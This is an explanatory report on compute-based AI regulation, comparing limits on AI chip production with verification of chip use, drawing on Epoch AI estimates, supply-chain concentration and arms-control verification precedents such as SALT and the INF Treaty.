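# Restricting AI chips or verifying their use: robustness and enforceability in compute-based AI regulation

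## Why regulators look to computing hardware

Compute-based AI regulation controls advanced artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. "Compute" means processing power and the chips that supply it. A government can impose a production limit, which caps or halts the manufacture of the specialised chips that AI needs, or of the machines that make them. Sales restrictions similarly keep chips from particular buyers. Alternatively, a government can rely on use verification, which leaves the chips with their owners and checks what the chips are computing. A production limit is simple to state and hard to evade, but it blocks harmless work along with dangerous work. Use verification could allow harmless work to continue if inspectors, or functions built into the hardware, can distinguish it from dangerous work, but part of the technology for doing so is unproven.

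### Training, inference and the measurement of compute

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, developers run large amounts of data through the network and adjust the weights step by step so that the output improves. Running the trained model, for instance to answer a question or write code, is called inference.

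Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes thousands of connected chips running for weeks or months. A single copy of the finished model runs on far fewer. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that inference for all users combined generally takes many times as much computing power as training, but any one user can do a good deal of inference on modest equipment.

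The unit for both is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single piece of arithmetic such as one addition or one multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware, much as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour. The size of a run follows from four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

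Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. Each H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second on numbers stored in 16 bits. For utilisation, 40 per cent is a reasonable assumption, and a comment under the LessWrong post *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* uses the same figure. Then:

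100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

A training run of that size is realistic. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, lists xAI's Grok 4 (2025) as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers may since have trained larger models without publishing the figures.

The formula is useful to a regulator because it gives an upper limit on the computation a set of chips can perform in a given period, whatever their owner reports. At 100 per cent utilisation, this cluster could perform at most about 8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at that precision. However, limiting the number of chips does not by itself limit the size of a run, because half as many chips can perform the same total in twice the time.

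AI chips also differ in speed, so a plain count of them is a poor measure of capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimates, therefore converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses specifications on paper, but real performance also depends on memory and on the links between chips, which matter a great deal for inference. Epoch AI's page *AI chips* reports that capacity for agentic inference (running AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, so a cap written in H100-equivalents would not have covered much of that growth.

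AI chips, as the term is used here, are data-centre processors that have little in common with the contents of a laptop. The H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and a current AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, a 2026 proposal for joint American and Chinese regulation of AI. It cites Plan A's estimate that training a frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. The largest successful decentralised training run had reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips. Regulators can therefore leave consumer hardware alone for now, although Plan A calls for reconsidering this if production of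 consumer hardware doubles.

### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

AI developers need compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the best of these for regulators to target because it can be detected and measured, people can be denied access to it, and its supply chain is concentrated.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs on the order of 100 megawatts of power and matching cooling, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in that size class existed in 2023. Whoever holds a chip can deny others access to it, and a chip running one user's work cannot run another's at the same time. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. Algorithms have no such physical presence, and once a researcher publishes a method, anyone can copy it easily. The US government tried to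 restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, but rate data and algorithms "low" on detectability and no better than "medium" on the other three.

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* gives much the same list and adds that frontier AI cannot do without compute, but it hardly counts as independent confirmation because it cites Sastry and colleagues. Excludability in particular is weaker in practice than in theory. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

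Governments could instead regulate the harmful use of AI products and leave their development alone, as they do in most other industries. Sastry and colleagues expect such rules to form part of any regime but doubt that they would suffice against the most severe risks. A copy of a model runs on so little hardware that regulators would struggle to find every deployment, and thieves or hostile states could run stolen copies. Some harms would also spread well beyond the place where the model runs. If a model designs a pathogen, for example, its user can send the design anywhere. Training a frontier model, by contrast, happens in a few large facilities, before there is a model to copy.

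Sastry and colleagues concede that rules on compute will do little about specialised models, including some with military uses, that can be dangerous without needing much compute. Such rules also become less effective over time because of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that lower the amount of compute needed for a given AI capability. A developer can then reach the same capability with fewer chips, so a limit fixed at one level of compute permits more capable systems each year.

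People also disagree about how much regulating compute would restrict liberty. The Astral Codex Ten post compares Plan A's rules to American controls on addictive medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspection while most other people notice nothing. The post argues that AI chips should be easier to regulate than medicines because there are fewer factories and larger companies own them. This is a fair point about who would do the administrative work, but it does less to address the concerns Sastry and colleagues raise about leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power through control over compute.

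### From the lithography machine to the finished model

The supply chain begins with the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which pattern silicon with features smaller than a virus. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a competitor could not quickly replace ASML. A rule could restrict how many machines ASML sells and to whom, which would limit how many advanced chip factories anyone can equip. Some analysts think manufacturers could get around such a rule by producing high-end chips without EUV, though significantly less efficiently.

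Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips but do not build them. They send the designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates the logic, the part of the chip that does the arithmetic, on silicon discs called wafers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced AI chips at approximately 90 per cent. A rule at this stage could cap output or require factories to register, admit inspectors and record every chip they ship. It would also have to cover manufacturers other than TSMC. US export controls restricted the Chinese company Huawei's access to TSMC, and Huawei now builds its Ascend chips, which made up roughly 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025, through a separate manufacturing chain.

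The logic is of little use without high-bandwidth memory, a fast, specialised memory that is also the most expensive component of an AI chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. They ship it to TSMC, which joins memory and logic in a single package using a process called CoWoS. Epoch AI names logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the three main bottlenecks in AI chip production, all in tight supply since 2023. Memory was perhaps the tightest in late 2025, when a Micron executive called the gap between demand and supply the most significant he had seen in 25 years in the industry. Regulators could restrict memory sales or access to packaging, and either measure would constrain even a manufacturer that got its logic elsewhere. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how states could enforce an international AI agreement, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that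 TSMC's packaging has no current alternative at comparable scale or yield.

Finished chips go into data centres, where ownership is nearly as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Rules at this stage concern who may hold chips and where. Under Plan A, buyers would register with the government, accept inspections and ask permission before reselling. Data centres would also have to register and be very secure against cyber-attack. The policies that Koopmanschap and Barten collect from eight earlier proposals include a registry of chip locations and restrictions on renting cloud capacity to customers in countries outside the agreement.

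Use verification begins in the data centre, where chips carry out training runs and inference. A government could require developers to report large training runs or seek approval for them. Inspectors could measure power and network traffic, or rerun declared work to see whether it gives the declared result. Large training runs depend on chips exchanging data quickly, so chip designers could also limit that speed. Watching only the famous companies would be a mistake. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (also called xAI) have the most compute of any AI developers, though it says it knows the American industry best. Yet three of these, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, together accounted for only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's article *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*.

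The last stage of the chain produces a file of weights. A rule can forbid a developer from publishing the file or offering the model as a service, and Plan A would stop companies from training new models with openly published weights after 2030. But anyone who obtains the file can copy it, and Sastry and colleagues rate trained models "low" on detectability. Later stages of the chain are closer to the harm, but a regulator must watch more parties, from one company in the Netherlands at the first stage to anyone with a copy of the file at the last.

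### How many AI chips there are

Epoch AI estimates that by late 2025 customers had received some 20 million AI chips from the five biggest designers. About one chip in two came from Nvidia, whose products supplied over 66 per cent of the computing capacity. Cumulative sales at the end of 2025 also came to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, a measure of computing capacity that will grow faster than the number of chips as chips get faster. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the TPU chips it supplies to Google, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

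Nobody has counted these chips directly. Epoch AI estimates their number from company revenue, prices, disclosures and media reports, and most of its 90 per cent confidence intervals span a factor of about two. The estimates leave out smaller designers and do not subtract chips that owners have retired. Some chips that have left the factory are also not yet running. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025; if it takes two, about 12 million were. A regime that had to account for all existing chips would therefore start with a total uncertain by several million.

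The total is also rising fast. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were roughly 4 million H100-equivalents. Extrapolating at the same growth rate puts the cumulative total near 40 million by the end of September 2026. Recent shipments therefore make up most of the stock at any time. A production limit would change the trend quickly, but it would leave tens of millions of H100-equivalents in place, and a government could control those only by verifying their use or taking them out of service.

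### Why the choice is live in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that about 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including Chinese-made chips. An agreement between the two countries would therefore cover most of the world's capacity, and the politics of 2026 were largely about whether one was possible.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress and that governments cooperate globally. Within days, Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that President Donald Trump had rejected a slowdown on the ground that America must stay ahead of China. At the BRICS summit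 in New Delhi, President Xi Jinping promoted a China-led network for open-source AI in developing economies. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States nevertheless announced on 25 September a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

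According to Hsiao, Amodei conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may not be achievable. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that experts disagree widely about hardware that rival states could use to check on each other. The most optimistic estimated that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others considered it impossible. If such hardware can be built, the two countries could agree on a pace and leave most chips running. Otherwise, an agreement would have to rely on human inspectors and cruder limits, such as how many chips each side may have.

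## What makes a rule robust, and what makes it enforceable

A rule on AI hardware can fail if it lacks any of four qualities. It is verifiable if others can tell whether parties obey it, enforceable if someone responds to breaches, robust if it keeps working despite evasion and new technology, and precise if it restricts the right things. A rule can have some of these qualities and lack others, so anyone who calls a rule unworkable should say which one is missing.

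### Four qualities of a rule

Verifiability is how confidently others can tell whether someone is obeying a rule. For international agreements, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) defines it as the extent to which member states can determine whether the others comply. Under the U.S. Code's *Verification of compliance* section, the Secretary of State likewise reports to Congress on the degree to which the United States can verify an arms control agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), Cold War specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied a certainty that nobody could attain. They spoke instead of "adequate" verification and rated their confidence in it on five levels, from high to very low.

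A rule is enforceable if others can detect, prove and respond to breaches with the technology, institutions and political will they have. A state can detect a breach and still fail to stop it. From 2013 the United States accused Russia of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia repeatedly denied it, and the United States said Russia deployed several battalions with the disputed missile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

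Robustness is how well a rule keeps its effect when parties try to evade it or when assumptions about technology prove wrong. Suppose a government requires a licence for every training run above a compute threshold and catches every company that trains without one. That rule is enforceable, but it isn't robust if a new method produces the same model with a tenth of the compute, because companies can then obey the law and still build what the government wanted to control.

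Precision is how closely a rule's restrictions match the harm its makers want to prevent. Detailed limits on how AI-enabled weapons behave would be precise, but Harack and colleagues rate their verifiability as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. A cap on a data centre's electricity use would be easier to verify, because inspectors could check it with a meter, but less precise, because it would restrict weather forecasting as much as the training of a dangerous model.

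### Evasion and mistaken assumptions

An article in War on the Rocks, an American outlet on military strategy, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a set amount of compute. A party could cheat by building a secret cluster, which the other would have to find. It could also spread one run across several companies or countries. Inspectors might then struggle to add up the computation or identify who was responsible, even if they knew about every chip involved.

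The article treats better algorithms as a separate problem, because a developer can benefit from them without intending to cheat. More inspectors would not help, because they would find developers complying fully with the rule. Someone must notice in time that the threshold needs lowering and have the authority to lower it.

Harack and colleagues try to design for both kinds of failure by making pessimistic assumptions about technology. They assume that developers can train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithmic progress may be rapid. A scheme that works under those assumptions should also work if the technology proves easier to control. But the regime must be larger, because inspectors have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

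### From detection to response

*Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014) divides the problem into three questions: whether inspectors can detect illegal activity, who decides that it is illegal, and what the response should be. Ifft considers the first fairly technical and the other two largely political.

Detection does not have to be certain to deter. *The politics of verification*, a chapter in a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, discusses secret underground nuclear tests. Scientists can calculate the chance that a network of seismographs will detect an explosion of a given size, but not how high that chance should be. One government might insist on 90 per cent, while another might think 30 per cent is enough to deter a cheat. The chance needed depends on what the cheat would gain and what it would lose if caught.

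A breach is harder to prove than to detect because the evidence is usually ambiguous. SIPRI's chapter *Technology and politics* points out that a satellite photograph or seismic trace at best identifies suspicious activity. Political leaders then decide whether the activity is a breach and whether the breach matters. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes this step as essentially political. Leaders can act on weaker evidence than a court would accept. In the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), Milburn and Watman argue that reasonable suspicion justifies asking the other side for an explanation, and that an evasive answer is itself evidence. A domestic regulator who wants to fine a chip owner will usually need stronger evidence.

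Ifft calls the response to violations probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) lists responses from inaction and renegotiation to sanctions and military action, and asks whether the violator and the enforcer differed in their stakes and resolve. That question matters for AI too, because a government whose companies earn large sums selling chips to a country may hesitate to stop the sales over one undeclared training run, even when the evidence is strong.

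### Adequate and effective verification

No inspection system finds everything, so negotiators have to decide which breaches it must catch. During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union, American officials settled on a standard of "adequate" verification. President Nixon used the phrase "adequately verifiable" in his instructions to the American delegation, and Congress wrote "adequate verification" into law in 1977. According to SIPRI, the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations considered a treaty adequately verifiable if American intelligence would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk in time for the United States to respond effectively.

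Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, argued that this put a cheat in a "double bind". Cheating small enough to stay hidden would bring no military advantage worth the political risk, while cheating large enough to be useful would be visible in time.

Some critics thought even minor breaches mattered, because they showed bad faith or tested whether the other side would react. Others wanted proof that the Soviet Union was hiding nothing, though SIPRI objects that no amount of evidence can prove this. The Reagan administration nevertheless adopted "effective" as a stricter standard. Eugene Rostow, its first arms control director, wanted provisions that would limit ambiguous situations as well as reveal real threats in time. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* (1987) defended the change by arguing that Soviet violations had been undeterred and often militarily significant,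 with the SS-25 missile as a leading example.

SIPRI's *Conclusion* takes the opposite view. It argues that a verification system can keep working only if its standard is to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond, because a system that treats every breach as equally important will collapse under the disputes it creates. Both publications argue for a policy, so neither settles the matter, but later American practice came close to SIPRI's view. By 2011 the Congressional Research Service was describing nearly the same test as in the 1970s under a different term. It explained "effectively verifiable" as confidence that the United States could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat.

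For compute, the double bind holds only if every breach large enough to matter is also large enough to detect. Algorithmic progress makes this condition harder to meet each year, because smaller clusters become significant. A regime can therefore meet the condition when it begins and fail it later, even if its inspectors are as good as before.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time between a party's decision to break an agreement and its reaching the prohibited capability. The standard of timely detection then amounts to an inequality:

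time to detect + time to prove + time to respond < breakout time

Milburn and Watman estimated that a major weapons programme in the 1970s took ten years or more to go from research to deployment. After the research stage, the Soviet Union would have had to hide development, testing, production and deployment. Even if the United States had only a 50 per cent chance of noticing each stage, the chance of missing all four would be 0.5^4, or about 6 per cent. This assumes that the four chances are independent, which makes the figure too low if, as is likely, a state that can hide one stage is better than average at hiding the next. Still, ten years would have given the United States a long time to notice something.

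A training run can be far quicker. With the H100 speed and 40 per cent utilisation assumed in the earlier example, a cluster performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip. The time to reach 10^25 FLOP is then:

- 1,000 chips: about 290 days
- 10,000 chips: about 29 days
- 100,000 chips: about 3 days

Having to build a secret data centre first adds to the warning time, but a party that already owns a declared cluster needs only to switch it from permitted to forbidden work. An inspector who visits the cluster once a month could arrive after the training run is over, and any response meant to prevent the model from existing has to come during the run.

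Regulators can gain time by setting the threshold well below the level they consider dangerous. Suppose danger begins at 10^27 FLOP and the limit is 10^25. The cluster of 100,000 chips would pass the limit on the third day but would need about 290 days to reach the dangerous level. If better algorithms cut the requirement to 10^26 FLOP, the same cluster would need only 29 days. An error about technology therefore makes the rule harder to enforce, because inspectors have weeks instead of months to act.

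### "No new AI chips may be made"

Inspectors could verify a ban on all AI chip production without knowing what any chip is computing. They could watch the few companies on which the supply chain depends, and any AI chip made after the ban's starting date would be a breach. SIPRI similarly concluded that total bans on weapons are easier to verify than numerical limits.

The double bind is also strong here. To increase the world stock of about 40 million H100-equivalents by a tenth, a cheater would have to make 4 million, roughly what the whole industry sold in the last quarter of 2025. A country with a smaller stock could gain a larger relative advantage from fewer chips, but it would still need factories, machines and memory from a supply chain that others watch. Breakout would be much faster if the halted factories kept their equipment and staff. But unlike a copied model, illegal chips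 are physical objects that a government can seize or destroy once it finds them.

Checking the ban would take some work because chip factories would go on making processors for phones and cars. Inspectors would have to tell these from AI chips, using a definition whose limits designers would have reasons to test. Exceptions would make this harder. SIPRI finds that a complete freeze on nuclear weapons would be highly verifiable, but that this advantage disappears if states may replace old weapons, because the factories keep running. Allowing worn-out AI chips to be replaced would have the same effect.

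The larger weakness is that the ban is imprecise. If production would otherwise have kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, a one-year ban would hold the stock near 40 million H100-equivalents when it might have reached about 100 million. Everyone who wanted the missing chips would have to do without them, including hospitals, scientists and companies that only run existing models. The ban would also still allow dangerous work on existing chips. One per cent of the stock, about 400,000 H100-equivalents, could match the largest known training run (about 5 × 10^26 FLOP) in roughly five weeks if the chips were in one well-connected cluster.

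These costs could make a production ban hard to keep in force even if it were easy to verify, because they would weaken political will. Governments of chip-making countries would have to give up a growing industry to join, and would face pressure to leave for as long as the ban lasted. Even a treaty with good inspection can lose domestic support. SIPRI notes that SALT received excellent compliance reports under Nixon, Ford and Carter, but that the Reagan administration then rejected it on the same evidence.

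### "No training run above 10^25 FLOP"

A ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP targets the harm more closely. It doesn't restrict inference, small models or most scientific computing, so it should cost less and be more widely accepted. Even so, training compute is only a rough measure of danger. A 10^25 limit would have allowed the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP respectively. They describe models only slightly above 10^24 FLOP as near the frontier in 2025.

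Nobody can see a FLOP total from outside a data centre. Satellites and intelligence agencies can find a large data centre and estimate its power supply, but Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot reliably learn in detail what other states' computers are doing unless those states cooperate. Inspectors would have to tell training from inference and add up the operations in each run, even when a run is interrupted or split across sites. They would have to do this at every large cluster, since one unmonitored cluster could carry out the forbidden run. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computations as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort. The five-year estimate is an expert forecast that depends on states making that effort.

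Small errors in accounting for chips also matter more than they did for warheads. SIPRI describes a proposal to stop production of nuclear explosives that would have counted as adequately verifiable even if a state could secretly produce 1 per cent of the American stockpile each year, enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Its supporters could argue that this would hardly upset the strategic balance, although Brown pointed out that no president could defend the figure in public. With AI chips, losing track of 1 per cent would be dangerous because that many could match the largest known run. But running them as a cluster would take around 400 megawatts, which would be much harder to hide than a gap in the chip count. Inspectors might reasonably tolerate such gaps if they were confident of finding large sites.

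### When robustness and enforceability conflict

Some measures make a rule both more robust and more enforceable. A rule aimed at something large, rare and hard to replace, such as an EUV lithography machine, is difficult to evade, and breaches are easy to detect for the same reason. Limits on chip production can also make it easier to verify how chips are used. While the stock of chips doubles every nine months, an inspectorate must grow at the same pace to keep covering the same share of it. If production stops, inspectors can cover a growing share of the stock.

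The choice of threshold, by contrast, often involves a trade-off between robustness and enforceability. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to halt the development of superintelligence, propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring above 10^22. They would also require every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. Low limits leave more room for error about algorithms. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so an unmonitored cluster of the permitted size poses little threat to the ban. It could pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, however, so enforcing the lower threshold would depend much more on owners reporting honestly. The rules would also apply to far more owners than if they covered only the largest data centres. Scher and colleagues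 acknowledge costs to industry, lost benefits from AI, the risk that inspections will leak secrets, and the current lack of political will for such an agreement.

A stricter rule can also make each remaining breach more valuable. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, argued in 1961 that inspection must increase as nuclear arsenals shrink, because ten hidden weapons matter more against 50 than against 5,000. By the same logic, a secret training run would bring a greater advantage if everyone else had stopped than if everyone were still advancing. SIPRI doubts that Wiesner's model holds in general. Demands for verification grew along with arsenals after 1961, which suggests that distrust grows with arsenals and might decline if both sides cut back. Negotiators could not count on this at the start of an AI agreement, when the parties would have no record of compliance.

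Thresholds that regulators can revise create another conflict between robustness and enforceability. Scher and colleagues would allow changes after the agreement takes effect, which protects it against algorithmic progress. But a government that accepts a limit of 10^25 FLOP may not accept 10^24 a year later, especially if its companies have planned around the first number. A fixed limit gives the parties a clear standard for judging breaches, but it slowly loses its effect as algorithms improve.

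## Limiting chip production

A limit on chip production avoids the need to choose and revise a threshold for training runs, because inspectors count chips rather than check what they compute. Negotiators still have to decide which chips the limit covers and how many to allow. Proposals range from yearly quotas to dismantling the industry.

### Caps, halts and destruction

A production cap limits how many AI chips factories may make each year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes one as part of a "pause button" for dangerous training runs. Chip-making countries would agree on quotas, divide them among their manufacturers and license the production. The US Drug Enforcement Administration already sets similar yearly quotas for controlled medicines, based on expected legitimate use. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues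 would also let its executive council cap yearly output at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows modest growth.

A halt sets the quota at zero. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a "Chip Production Moratorium", a worldwide pause in the production of new AI compute, and argues for it on the grounds that the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a halt as part of a wider ban on AI development. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that stopping production would be simple, but it describes its ideas as first drafts by people who are not experts in international law. Scher and colleagues treat a full halt as a fallback. Production would stop at any plant that inspectors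 could not monitor, and it could stop everywhere if monitoring and measures against smuggling proved infeasible.

Halting only the construction of new plants would let existing ones keep running at their present capacity. None of these proposals relies on this approach, but strict controls on chip-making machines would have much the same effect.

The most drastic option is to destroy existing chips and close the factories that make them. Governments could buy out the companies and pay owners a premium for handing in their chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure for superintelligence, giving others far more time to intervene. They still chose to keep existing chips so that people could keep using today's models.

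The table compares the stock of AI chips after three years of each policy. It starts from a stock of about 40 million H100-equivalents in September 2026 and output of about 8 million a quarter, both extrapolated from Epoch AI's estimates. It assumes that owners retire 10 per cent of their chips each year.

| Policy | Stock after three years (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| No limit, stock grows 2.5-fold a year | about 625 |
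| No new plants | about 115 |
| Cap that only replaces retired chips | 40 |
| Halt on all production | about 29 |
| Destruction | only hidden chips |

The figure for "no new plants" is probably too low, because designers would keep getting more performance out of each wafer. Even so, most of the reduction comes from ending growth. A full halt removes only 11 million more than a cap at replacement level. Its main advantage over the cap is that it is easier to verify.

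### How inspectors would enforce a limit

The parties would first define an AI chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using computing density, memory bandwidth or scores on a standard benchmark. Every plant that made such chips would then register with an international body and report how many it made, their specifications and where it sent the chips. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared data centre. They would monitor factories that make high-bandwidth memory as well as those that make logic chips.

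Inspectors could check a plant's reports against its equipment. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, point out that a plant's floor area and its number of lithography machines put an upper limit on its output. For the machines, the calculation is:

maximum chips per year = machines × wafer passes per machine ÷ passes per wafer × chips per wafer

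Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that one machine can make 800,000 passes a year, each wafer needs 20 passes, and a finished wafer holds 60 AI chips. The machine can then pattern 40,000 wafers a year, enough for 2.4 million AI chips, and a plant with ten machines could make 24 million. If the plant mostly makes phone processors and has a licence for one million AI chips, its machines could make many times its quota. Counting machines would reveal an undeclared plant, but not whether a declared one was exceeding its quota.

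Inspectors of a working plant need to know which chips are on the wafers. Al Ramiah and colleagues would require manufacturers to log each batch in a tamper-proof digital ledger, which auditors would compare with factory output and shipping records. Wasil and colleagues suggest examining sample chips, possibly midway through production, to check for required security features. This could also reveal AI chips that the plant had declared as something else.

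Arms control offers some precedents. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years, and could weigh or sometimes X-ray any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Scher and colleagues cite this precedent but concede that chips are harder to monitor, because it is hard to tell what a chip does by looking at it. Chips are also small enough to carry out of a factory in a briefcase. Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are a closer match, since chemical plants also make mostly legitimate products. According to Wasil and colleagues, those inspectors tour the plant, draw up a plan, carry out physical checks and review the records, and they inspect more intensively where the chemicals are more dangerous.

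Controls on equipment and materials would make it harder to add capacity. Al Ramiah and colleagues would require sellers to declare any transfer of EUV machines, chip-design software, photomasks (the stencils for the circuit pattern), specialised gases, or equipment for packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Scher and colleagues would normally let member states sell each other chips, but a sale of chip-making equipment would need the consensus of the executive council. Chips typically last only a few years, whereas a country could join the treaty, build factories, withdraw and then make chips for many years.

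Finally, limiting production requires watching for new factories. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for this as "high" in readiness, meaning that no technical obstacle remains. They give the same rating to verifying that a plant has shut down, which inspectors could do with satellite images and electricity readings. They rate inspecting working plants and restricting equipment only "medium", because both would take significant effort to put into practice. Their ratings, which they call preliminary, suggest that a plant's closure is easier to verify than a limit on its output. But a halt on AI chips alone would not close the plants that also make phone processors, so inspectors would still have to go inside those.

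### Why evasion would be difficult

Scher and colleagues report that most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Inspectors could monitor these and the other advanced plants without checking millions of chips in thousands of data centres. AI developers would not have to show inspectors any code or data.

A secret chip factory would be hard to build, and a cheat would have to hide it for years before getting any chips. The essay *Slowing Moore's Law* proposed regulating chip factories to delay brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer. It reports that Intel's Fab 42 required 24,000 tons of reinforcing steel, about 10.5 million hours of labour and a crane that arrived in around 250 truckloads. It gives one plant's power consumption as 55 to 65 megawatts. Yudkowsky and Soares write that each EUV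 machine is the size of a school bus and weighs 200 tons. They expect that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to replicate the supply chain.

*Slowing Moore's Law* also answers the objection that regulation would push production into many small plants, arguing that the industry's economics favour a few giant ones. The number of manufacturers fell from 20 at the older 130-nanometre generation to five at the 22- and 20-nanometre generation. This argument is persuasive for companies, which have to sell chips at a profit. A government that wanted chips for a secret AI project could accept very high costs, though it would still need the chipmaking machines.

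A legal plant that secretly made extra chips would be a more serious problem. At 60 chips per wafer, 100,000 AI chips, enough for a very large training cluster, would take about 1,700 wafers. The machine in the example above could pattern that many in roughly two weeks. The logic dies would still need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, so inspectors who also monitored those stages would have other chances to notice the extra production.

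### Existing chips and consumer hardware

A production limit does not affect chips that are already in use. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from these chips depends on the absolute number that are unmonitored. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s can train the same model whether it makes up 1 per cent of the world's capacity or 0.1 per cent. Some people argue that existing chips hardly matter when the stock is growing fast, because new chips will soon make up most of the world's computing power. That reasoning would not apply after a halt in production, when the old chips would remain most of the stock for as long as they worked.

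Consumer hardware is a smaller concern at first. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that AI chips perform tens to thousands of times better than ordinary processors on AI work. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they make up a 30-fold gap in about three years and a 1,000-fold gap in just over six. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous if this continued. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. Partly for this reason, they want to restrict research as well as hardware.

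### Better algorithms on the same chips

Effective compute is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms running on it. If a new method halves the number of operations needed to train a model of given ability, the same chips have twice the effective compute. After a halt in production:

effective compute after t years = stock × (1 − retirement rate)^t × (algorithmic gain)^t

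If chip production halts, owners retire 10 per cent of their chips a year, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, developers' effective compute after three years will be 0.9^3 × 3^3, or about 20, times what it was. If the chip stock had instead grown 2.5-fold a year, the multiple would be 2.5^3 × 3^3, or about 420, so the halt prevents most of the growth but not all of it.

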